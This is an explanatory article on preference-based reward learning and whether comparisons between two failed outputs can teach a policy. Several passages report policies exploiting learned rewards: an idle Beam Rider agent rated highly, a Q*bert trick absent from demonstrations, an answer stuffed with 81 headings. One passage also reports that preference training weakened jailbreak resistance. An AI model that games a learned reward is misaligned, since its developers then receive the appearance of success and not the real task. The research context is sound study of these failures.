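# Comparing two failures and the cold-start problem in learning from preferences

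## How reward models learn from comparisons, and why the first ones compare failures

Learning from preferences is a family of methods for training AI systems on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Engineers use it when a task is easy to judge but hard to specify. Few people could write down a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer, but most can look at two attempts and pick the better one. The system being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that turns a prompt or a situation into a response or an action. Engineers usually use the judgements first to train a second system, the *reward model*, which gives each output a score. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred outputs score higher than the ones they beat, and the policy then learns to produce outputs that score highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement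 Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with much of ChatGPT's success.

In the first phase of training, the *cold start*, the outputs in those comparisons come from a policy that can do little or none of the task. Most of them are *failures*, meaning they fall below the *acceptance threshold*, the quality an output must reach before a judge or an automatic check accepts it. A judge can still choose between two failures. The choice reflects the *quality gap*, which is how much better one output is than the other, but not where either stands relative to the threshold. How much a policy can learn from such choices is disputed.

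### Clips, choices and a learned reward

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Its system runs three processes at the same time. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and asks a person to compare them. The reward model trains on all the answers collected so far, and the algorithm uses its new predictions to train the policy.

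The method worked with little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and robots trained on 700 answers per task did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, given in under an hour. On Atari, with 5,500 answers per game, the results were more mixed.

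Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people's comparisons were much more consistent. A score out of ten would have given some information about how good each attempt was, which a comparison does not.

The person had four possible answers: left, right, "tie" and "can't tell". If they chose one clip, the label stored in the database put all its weight on that clip. A tie put half the weight on each, which pulls the two predicted rewards together. Pairs marked "can't tell" were left out. No answer meant "both are bad", and a tie between two hopeless clips got the same label as a tie between two good ones. The instructions for the pendulum task, where the robot has to keep a pole upright, warned contractors to expect "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen".

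Under the Atari instructions, contractors were to treat a clip as "purely average play" if it began after the player had already died. This gave them one small fixed reference point, but it could affect the reward model only through their choice of one clip over another.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its missing zero

To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used an assumption with a long history. *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who arrived at it independently in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of output A. The *Bradley–Terry model* makes the chance that a judge prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

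P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 5 gives more than 99%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. For a clip, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over its time steps.

Training then minimizes the loss

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

averaged over all labels. Each label pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. A pair at 50–50 gets a push of 0.5, and a pair the model already predicts at 99% gets almost none. Christiano and colleagues made one adjustment, an assumed 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people slip even on obvious pairs. The adjusted prediction still depends only on the difference.

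Adding the same constant c to every reward doesn't change the model's predictions, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Rewards of −6 and −5 predict a 73% preference for the higher-scoring output, and so do rewards of 4 and 5. The loss on a label is also the same, about 0.31 if the higher-scoring output wins. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish these reward models, even though the first pair of scores may seem to describe two failures and the second pair two successes.

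With language models, comparisons usually leave more than a single constant undetermined. Judges normally compare two answers to the same prompt, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that one can then add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted preference. So the labels don't determine whether an answer that scores 2 on a medical question is better than one that scores 1 on a coding question. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, also allow judges to compare answers to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would put all the prompts on a common scale, with only one overall constant left undetermined.

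Comparisons don't determine a zero point for the scores, so every implementation has to choose one. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero, noting that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined", and *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) leaves the constant terms out of the reward network. These choices are bookkeeping, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, made a more meaningful one. It shifted the reward model so that answers written by human labelers scored zero on average. The sign of a score then roughly indicates whether an answer is better or worse than a typical human demonstration. However, the same correction applies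 to all prompts, and the average demonstration is not obviously the least that a user would accept.

The constant hardly matters for choosing among answers to one prompt. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that picking the best of several samples requires only the right order. The constant also doesn't affect policy training in the usual setup, where a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because it shifts every answer's reward by the same amount. It does matter for deciding whether the best available answer is good enough to show, or whether training can stop. Those decisions need an acceptance threshold, which has to come from outside the comparisons. One possible source is an outside option, an added choice of "none of these".

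In tasks that unfold over time, a constant added to the reward at every time step cancels between clips of equal length, but not between a long episode and a short one. If a robot's fall ends the episode, a positive constant rewards staying up and a negative constant rewards falling quickly, regardless of which clips people preferred. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an early ending gives away information about the goal, but the change also prevents this problem.

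### What a comparison between two failures can identify

Comparisons never determine the absolute level of reward, whether the outputs succeed or fail. A comparison between two failures also leaves out other information.

Suppose the reward is linear: a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ, where φ lists the measurable properties of an output and w lists how much each is worth. The amount a label can teach about the weights has a standard measure, the Fisher information. Its inverse approximates the spread of the errors in the estimated weights once there are many labels. For a single comparison, as Shen and colleagues set out, it is

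information = p(1 − p) × (φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ,

where p is the chance that A wins. The second factor is the outer product of the feature difference with itself, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j.

This expression does not depend on how good the two outputs are in absolute terms. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when either output is equally likely to be preferred. It is still 0.20 at a 73% preference, and it falls below 0.01 once the rewards are five units apart. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. They recommend pairs with moderate reward differences and varied features. Two failures can meet that description as well as two successes can, so by this measure a well-chosen pair of failures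 may be more informative than a failure and a success whose rewards are far apart.

Comparisons between failures are less informative if human judges respond less strongly to the differences between them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by a factor β for how strongly the judge's choice responds to it, and the information in a label then scales with β squared. If judges respond half as strongly as usual when comparing failures, each label provides at most a quarter of the usual maximum information.

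The problem with comparing failures lies in the feature difference. For example, suppose a robot must place a cup on a shelf, and its clips have three features, each 0 or 1 at the end of the clip: "hand near cup", "cup grasped" and "cup placed". Their true weights are 1, 2 and 5. Early in training the robot never places the cup, so its clips are of three kinds: the hand is away from the cup, near it without holding it, or near it and holding it. This allows three comparisons between different kinds.

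| Comparison | Difference in "near" | Difference in "grasped" | Difference in "placed" | Chance the first wins | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand near cup against hand elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 0.197 |
| Cup grasped against hand near cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 0.105 |
| Cup grasped against hand elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 0.045 |

With 100 labels of each kind, the total information is about 24 for "near" and 15 for "grasped", with an entry of about 4.5 linking them. Inverting this two-by-two block gives standard errors of roughly 0.21 on the first weight and 0.27 on the second. These are fairly small compared with the true weights of 1 and 2, so the reward model has learned from failures alone that approaching the cup is worth something and that grasping it adds about twice as much.

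The row and column for "placed" contain only zeros. The push that a label gives to a weight is proportional to the difference in that feature, and here the difference is always 0 − 0. Three hundred labels leave the third weight exactly where it started, and so would three million. (The same would happen if every clip showed the cup on the shelf. What the weight needs is a pair that differs in that respect.)

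Leaving a weight at its starting value of zero can make the reward model score a failure above a success. A robot that puts the cup down has to let go of it, so a successful clip has "near" at 1, "grasped" at 0 and "placed" at 1. If the first two weights are learned correctly but the third is still zero, success scores 1 and holding the cup in the air scores 3. The reward model therefore predicts an 88% probability that a judge would prefer the robot that never lets go. Under the true weights, success scores 6, and the judge would prefer it 95% of the time.

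Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove the general result that the estimated weights approach the true ones as labels accumulate, with the error measured only along feature differences that occur in the data. In their smallest example, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. They also construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward stays, on average, at least 0.1 below the best possible reward, however many comparisons it gets. A cautious policy, which discounts actions that the data cover poorly, does approach the best reward in the same problem. This caution would not help the robot, because its data do not cover clips with a placed cup.

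The linear model with fixed features makes the case look simpler than it is. A neural reward model learns its own features, and one of them might track the height of the cup, which goes up when the robot lifts it and stays up when the cup is on the shelf. Labels on failures would then also change the scores of successes, perhaps in the right direction. The labels don't determine that direction, which depends on how the network extrapolates.

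Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, with artificial labels based on the true score. The model captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part led to odd behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played very long volleys. Plausibly, this happened because an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained far more information about losing points than about winning them. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented the problem, which suggests that the main risk is that comparisons stop while the policy is still failing, or that the policy never gets past failure.

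### Where the failures come from

In the robotics experiments, a quarter of the comparisons, which is 175 for a budget of 700, came from an untrained policy with random initial settings. In the Atari experiments, 500 comparisons came from such a policy. The researchers then lowered the rate of labelling as training went on, so the early policy received a disproportionate share of the labels. They did this because a policy that follows a bad reward model from the outset may never recover. For the same reason, they trained the Atari reward model on those first labels before the policy began to learn.

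Contractors needed rules for ranking failures. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the first priority was to stand upright. Failing that, the robot's centre should be as high as possible, and if neither robot was upright, speed could break the tie. Human labels did significantly better on this task than artificial labels computed from the true reward, which Christiano and colleagues attributed to the preference for standing. In the racing game Enduro, a player who acts at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives a learner little useful feedback. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the policy that learned from their judgements beat a standard algorithm with access to the score.

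Language models also start badly, though not from random behaviour. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, it continues a prompt without treating it as a request. Lambert gives the example of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. A judge could choose between two such continuations even though neither is an answer.

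At any stage of training, hard tasks produce pairs in which both attempts fail. If a policy succeeds on one attempt in a hundred and its attempts are independent, both attempts in a pair fail 98% of the time. The share is 81% at one success in ten, and still 25% at one in two. Difficulty is relative to the policy. A stronger policy fails less often on the same tasks, but its developers then give it harder ones, and the share of double failures rises again.

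### Other ways to train

Comparisons seldom work alone, and four other tools come up throughout the debate.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses by raising the probability of each word in them. A person or another model must first produce good responses. For InstructGPT, labelers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and most of the comparisons used responses from models already trained on these demonstrations. The labelers also marked whether an answer failed to follow the instruction, but the reward model's loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses only the rankings.

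*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Zhao derives it from the usual setup, in which a penalty of strength β keeps the policy π close to a reference policy π₀, normally the model before preference training. In that setup the best policy implies a reward for each answer, namely β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry loss and the constant cancels, which leaves

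loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)) ] ).

Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. If the winner is a failure, the update pushes towards a failure.

A *verifier* is an automatic check that marks an attempt as a success or failure, such as a test suite for code or an answer key for mathematics. Its marks provide the fixed reference point that comparisons lack. Lambert describes reward models that learn from these marks one answer at a time and predict the probability that an answer is correct, which is meaningful on its own. Some researchers instead pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and apply the Bradley–Terry loss. Every pair then contains a success, but the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score again has no absolute meaning.

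The *group-relative advantage* turns scores into a training signal for the policy, most prominently in the GRPO algorithm. The policy makes several attempts at one prompt, and the advantage of each attempt is its score minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass and a pass counts as 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Subtracting the average removes any constant added to every score, much as the Bradley–Terry model does, so there is no training signal from a group in which all attempts fail or all succeed.

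### Four views and four questions

Some people think the gap between two failures is enough to learn from, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, not their absolute level. On this view, a policy can improve from bad to less bad to good with the same kind of label throughout. Others object that such comparisons reward the wrong things, because what separates two failures, such as a firm grip on a cup, may not be what separates failure from success. A third group would let judges answer "both are bad". A fourth would keep the answer format but have developers improve the starting behaviour first, for instance by SFT, and collect comparisons once there is something worth comparing.

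The disagreement is largely about facts. One question is whether people, and the models that often judge in their place, can tell which of two failures is worse. If they can, the next question is whether a reward model that ranks poor answers correctly also ranks good ones correctly. Another is whether "both are bad" means the same thing late in a project as at the start, and for a summary as for a proof. The last is how learning can start when every attempt fails.

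## The view that the gap between two failures is enough to learn from

On this view, a comparison between two failures can show a policy which direction to improve in. Suppose a judge prefers a clip in which a robot falls after three steps to one in which it falls after one. The label favours walking further before falling, and nothing in it limits a policy that learns this preference to three steps. Copying the better clip would only produce another robot that falls after three. So the better example doesn't have to be good, as long as what makes it better still matters at higher levels of performance.

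The early evidence came from games and simulated robots. Since 2025 most of it has come from language models.

### Beating the best demonstration

The usual ways of learning from examples are behavioural cloning, which copies a demonstrator's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would make the demonstrator look nearly optimal and then trains a policy on it. If the demonstrator plays badly, both usually produce a policy that plays badly. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) looked instead for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank above others.

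Their method, T-REX, starts from a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It takes short clips from pairs of demonstrations, and each clip inherits the rank of its demonstration. Using the Bradley–Terry loss, a reward model then learns to give more total reward to the clip from the better demonstration. Finally, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a new policy on the learned reward. Nobody supplies labels after the first ranking. For each Atari game, the researchers used 12 demonstrations from partly trained policies, ranked by true score, which gives 66 comparisons. They hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the reward model couldn't use them.

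| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

The T-REX scores are averages over 30 plays for the best of three training runs. They exceed the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than double it in four. The method also worked on two of three simulated robots. The worst nine demonstrations of a one-legged hopper covered at most 3.7 units of distance, and T-REX learned a policy from them that covered 15.1. A policy trained on the true reward covered 15.9.

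Brown and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with the true scores of play much better than the demonstrations it was trained on, because a high score alone doesn't show that the model extrapolated. The predictions and true scores agreed well in five of the eight games. The clearest case is Space Invaders, where the frames with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the aliens. The model had apparently learned that fewer aliens are better and extended this to frames with none.

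The ranking doesn't have to be very accurate. When crowd workers ranked the same Atari demonstrations, their majority votes agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. People may not even need to judge the demonstrations. On the robot tasks, the researchers also tried ranking demonstrations produced later in the policy's training above earlier ones, and mostly got comparable results. *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea within single demonstrations. A person searching for a target with an ultrasound probe tends to get better views as the search goes on, so later images rank above earlier ones. In a small simulated test with demonstrations that involved searching, this method earned an average return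 of 7.42, against 3.31 for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning.

Some of the T-REX results count against the view, or at least don't support it. In Hero, which involves a maze and several goals, the policy scored zero. A four-legged robot reached only 7.3 units, though its demonstrations reached up to 54.6. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games without a clear winner, which resembles how the policy that Christiano and colleagues trained on early comparisons alone behaved. The very high Q*bert score is weak evidence because the reward model predicted scores poorly in that game. The policy had learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly, a trick that appeared in no demonstration.

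### Why rankings can carry more than demonstrations

Brown, Goo and Niekum supplied the theory later the same year in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). A perfect demonstration shows that one way of acting is at least as good as all the others, but it doesn't rank the others. A reward function can therefore fit the demonstration exactly and still give a near miss and a disaster the same reward. Ranking the near miss above the disaster rules out that reward function.

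With a linear reward, preferring A to B means that w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive. Each comparison therefore cuts the space of possible weights with a plane and discards everything on one side. If the planes were random, each cut would remove half of what remained on average, and seven comparisons would be enough to remove 99% of the possible reward functions, whether or not A was a good example.

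But comparisons between failures don't give random cuts. When a robot never places the cup on the shelf, no comparison constrains the weight on "cup placed". Brown and colleagues accept that random cuts can't be achieved in practice, and try to approximate them with a wide variety of behaviour.

They also prove a condition under which the new policy is certain to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return must be larger than

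ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ),

where ε_Φ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from optimal behaviour, ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the required shortfall. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet, which sounds like good news for learning from failures. The reason is only that a bad demonstrator is easy to beat. A policy can satisfy the condition and still fail at the task.

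D-REX, the practical part of the work, makes its own rankings. It clones the demonstrator, replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones, and ranks runs with less noise above runs with more. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. Pong was again the exception, with an average of −9.5 against a best demonstration of 14. This matters for the cold start because any policy can be made worse on purpose and compared with the worse version, as long as it starts out better than random.

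The purest test of learning from bad behaviour is a small experiment in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced Bayesian REX, which uses a ranking to estimate a range of plausible reward functions instead of a single one. On 100 random grid worlds of 36 squares, Bayesian REX was given random walks ranked by their true reward, while a rival method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, was given the same number of optimal demonstrations. The table shows how far the resulting policies fell short of the best possible return.

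| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With ten or more, ranked random walks were as good as perfect demonstrations. The walks showed no skill, but the ranking made up for that. The small grid helped, though. There were only four features to learn about, and an agent that wanders for 20 steps over 36 squares will often come across them by chance, so the comparisons could cover everything the reward depended on.

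### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made the same case for language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where "delta" means the quality gap. They propose that in some natural preference pairs, the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already do, so imitating it through SFT hurts or at best doesn't help, but preference training on the pair still improves the model beyond the quality of that answer.

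Their first experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many language models that GPT-4 had scored. They removed every answer from a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The best remaining model was rated 1,091, below the two Llama models they wanted to improve, which were rated 1,103 and 1,176. They then trained each Llama model with DPO on the pairs, or with SFT on the chosen answers alone. The larger model, Llama-3.1-8B (8B means eight billion parameters), initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. DPO raised its average to 64.5 and SFT lowered it to 56.1. For the 3B model, the average went from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO and to 54.0 with SFT. The gains from DPO were small, but training the models to imitate the same chosen answers made them clearly worse.

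The next experiment replaced quality with something a program can count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B produced 5.9 headings on average when asked to include some. The researchers trained it on answers with exactly two, three or nine headings.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
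| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections reduced the number of sections it wrote, as one would expect, since it already wrote almost six. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the number to 81.1. Reversing the labels lowered the number, and pairs without a gap left it nearly unchanged, so the model learned the direction of the gap rather than a general tendency to add headings.

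A third experiment returned to general quality and used the model's own answers. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and the 3B model answer the same 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers, so the chosen answers were never better than what it could already write. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. A gain of 0.4 is weak evidence, but the three results are in the order that the hypothesis predicts. Any developer who has a weaker model can also use this set-up.

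### An 8B model trained on a 3B model's answers

Geng and colleagues based their large-scale test on Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning a Llama base model into an assistant. The original recipe uses answers from strong models to about 271,000 prompts, and scoring them with GPT-4o costs roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family. They counted the larger model's answer as the better one without using a judge, which agreed with GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time.

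| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original preference data. Data from the same pair of Qwen models also matched the original when training started from a different model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). SimPO, an alternative to DPO, worked nearly as well.

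Qwen 3B and the student had almost the same average, but Qwen was far ahead in competition mathematics, with 63.1 against 31.2 on the MATH benchmark. About 85% of the student's total gain came from benchmarks on which Qwen 3B was already ahead of it. Some of that gain may have come from answers that were better than the student's own, which every theory of training would predict. But not all of it can have, because on AlpacaEval 2, which scores open-ended answers, the student went from 12.2 to 36.1, about twice Qwen's 17.8. The Llama pair is a clearer case because Llama 3B started just below the student on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with 75.7 against 76.0, and the student still rose to 81.5.

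To see how good the chosen answers have to be, the researchers built 21 datasets from all pairs of seven Qwen models between 0.5B and 72B. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and more so the stronger that model was. DPO helped with chosen answers from a model of any size. It helped less when they came from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, and improving them beyond the student's level made little further difference. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on the 72B model's answers, although the student had already been through SFT on stronger data.

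So the view does have a minimum standard. The chosen answer has to be roughly as good as those the student can already produce, but it doesn't have to reach an acceptance threshold. A student that fails at everything can meet this standard with its own failures, provided it can find or make worse ones.

The student's results also depended on the size of the gap. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of either the 32B or the 14B model, and its probabilities for both answers in each pair fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, because both answers were much better than its own.

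The safety results show that learning from a gap can also make the student worse. All the preference datasets, including the original, weakened the student's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The dataset that was best for general ability lowered resistance the most, from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1), so preferring its answers probably also taught the student that weakness.

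### A proof for yes-or-no questions

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from a gap can work in a simple setting. An input x is a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The right answer is yes if x lies on one side of a plane through the origin and no if it lies on the other. A vector θ* of length 1, perpendicular to the plane, defines the task. Every model is also a vector, and its error rate is its angle to θ* divided by π. α is the cosine of that angle, so a higher α means a more accurate model. The student has α₀, the better teacher has α_c and the worse teacher has α_r. The only requirement on the teachers' accuracy is that α_c is greater than α_r, so both may be worse than the student.

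For each input, training raises the probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the worse teacher's. If the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. If they disagree, the student's vector moves by

η (y_c − y_r) x,

where η is the learning rate and y_c and y_r are the teachers' answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The student's own prediction has dropped out of the formula. Averaged over all inputs, the movement is proportional to v = θ_c − θ_r, the difference between the two teachers' vectors after scaling both to length 1.

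The part of v that points towards θ* is exactly α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. The rest of v points sideways and comes from the teachers' mistakes. It does harm if it reinforces the student's own mistakes. Call this overlap s. Training improves the student, at least at first, exactly when

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ s > 0.

With many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so if the teachers' mistakes are random, s is close to zero and most pairs of teachers meet the condition. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once d is above 2,000. The last part of the proof replaces the average movement with real batches of examples. It shows that with large enough batches and a small enough learning rate, random error cancels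 at most half of the gain.

Teachers that are right only 40% and 30% of the time, worse than a coin toss, have the same difference in α as teachers at 70% and 60%, so the formula gives them the same guarantee. This is the strongest form of the claim that the level doesn't matter, but it depends on there being only two possible answers. Learning to avoid the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means learning to give the right one. A proof or a program can be wrong in many ways, and avoiding one error may just lead to another.

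The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. If all the mistakes in the 80% example are exactly perpendicular, the student peaks at about 80.2%. With more training, it keeps moving in the same fixed direction v, and its accuracy eventually falls to 57%. To avoid this, the theorem requires training to stop early, at a point that depends on κ and therefore on the three models' accuracies, which comparisons don't provide.

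The assumption that mistakes are random is also a strong one. Mistakes that both teachers make are harmless because they cancel in the difference, but mistakes that the student shares with only the better teacher are dangerous. These seem quite likely when the better teacher is closer than the worse one to the student in size and training.

### A direction without a stopping point

The bold-section experiment shows the same problem in a real language model. After training on pairs of three sections against two, the model produced an average of 81.1 sections, and in a sample answer nearly every word was its own heading. This counted as a great success by the experiment's definition of quality, but any reader would consider the answer bad. Every label in the data favoured more sections, and no pair contained an answer with too many.

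Learned rewards from games have this fault too. In Beam Rider, the demonstrations that scored more also tended to last longer. Brown and colleagues tested a policy that did nothing, which let it survive until the emulator shut down after almost 100,000 steps. Its average rating across the plausible reward functions was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best real player they tested, but its true score was zero. Length was a very poor guide to score outside the demonstrations. The spread of ratings did contain a warning, because the idle policy was rated −1,557 or lower under the most pessimistic 5% of the reward functions.

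The obvious reply is to keep comparing. A judge who saw 81 headings next to six would choose the six, and the next round of training would move back toward fewer headings. There is some evidence that this works quickly. In Breakout, the predicted return of an idle policy was three times that of the best of four partly trained players. The researchers then added one idle run at the bottom of the ranking and one run by a strong policy at the top, and the predicted return of doing nothing fell from 41.2 to −5.0. The reply is good, but it gives up part of the original claim, because it allows that a gap between two poor examples may be enough for the next step of training but not for all of it.

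Developers can also measure how well the model performs. For the experiment with the model's own answers, Geng and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark whose problems have known solutions. That accuracy helped them decide how far to move the model in the direction given by the preference pairs.

### From weak answers to failed ones

Most of this evidence concerns answers that are weak compared with the student, but not necessarily failures. Qwen 3B solves more than three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and GPT-4o rated its answers in the Tülu experiment 3.98 out of 5 on average, so many of those pairs must have contained an answer that a user would accept. Most Atari games have no pass mark, but Pong has a winner, and T-REX went from losing by six points to losing by two. Geng and colleagues do cite earlier work by Yao and colleagues with pairs in which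 both answers are verifiably wrong.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this view more closely in *Decomposing the Delta*. They first repeated the main result on mathematical reasoning. Training an 8B student to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking the answers, improved it about as much as training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made the student worse. The researchers then built four preference datasets from a single 4B model's solutions to the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions. The student began at about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its score the most, to 73.0%. Training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another raised it the least, to 71.9%.

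The 0.8-point gain from pairs of wrong answers is weaker support than it looks, because preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones also improved the student. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversed pairs did harm. If training helps even with reversed labels, the gain may owe little to one answer being less wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude, perhaps rightly, that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. When they selected pairs by how much more coherent the chosen solution's steps were, training on 5,000 pairs worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. But those pairs came from a 32B model and a 3B model, so the result is little evidence about learning from two failures.

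Double failures can be common in this kind of data even when nobody plans them. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) applied the recipe to reasoning tasks and to search tasks, where a model looks up information in several steps, and checked the pairs against known answers. Only 18% to 24% of pairs had one right answer and one wrong one, and in most of the others both were wrong. When only one answer was right, it came from the larger model 85% to 89% of the time on search tasks but about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. It is unknown whether the larger model's wrong answers were better than the smaller model's, and pairs from one family of search models did not improve a stronger student.

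The most serious challenge is to the cheap way of labelling. According to Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 have used it alongside a judge and found that the two complement each other. But when the same two models write every pair, any habit that one has and the other lacks predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses numbered lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 40%. A rule that looks only for lists then identifies the chosen answer 70% of the time, by the formula

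accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|,

where p_c and p_r are the two rates. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, since the rates stay the same.

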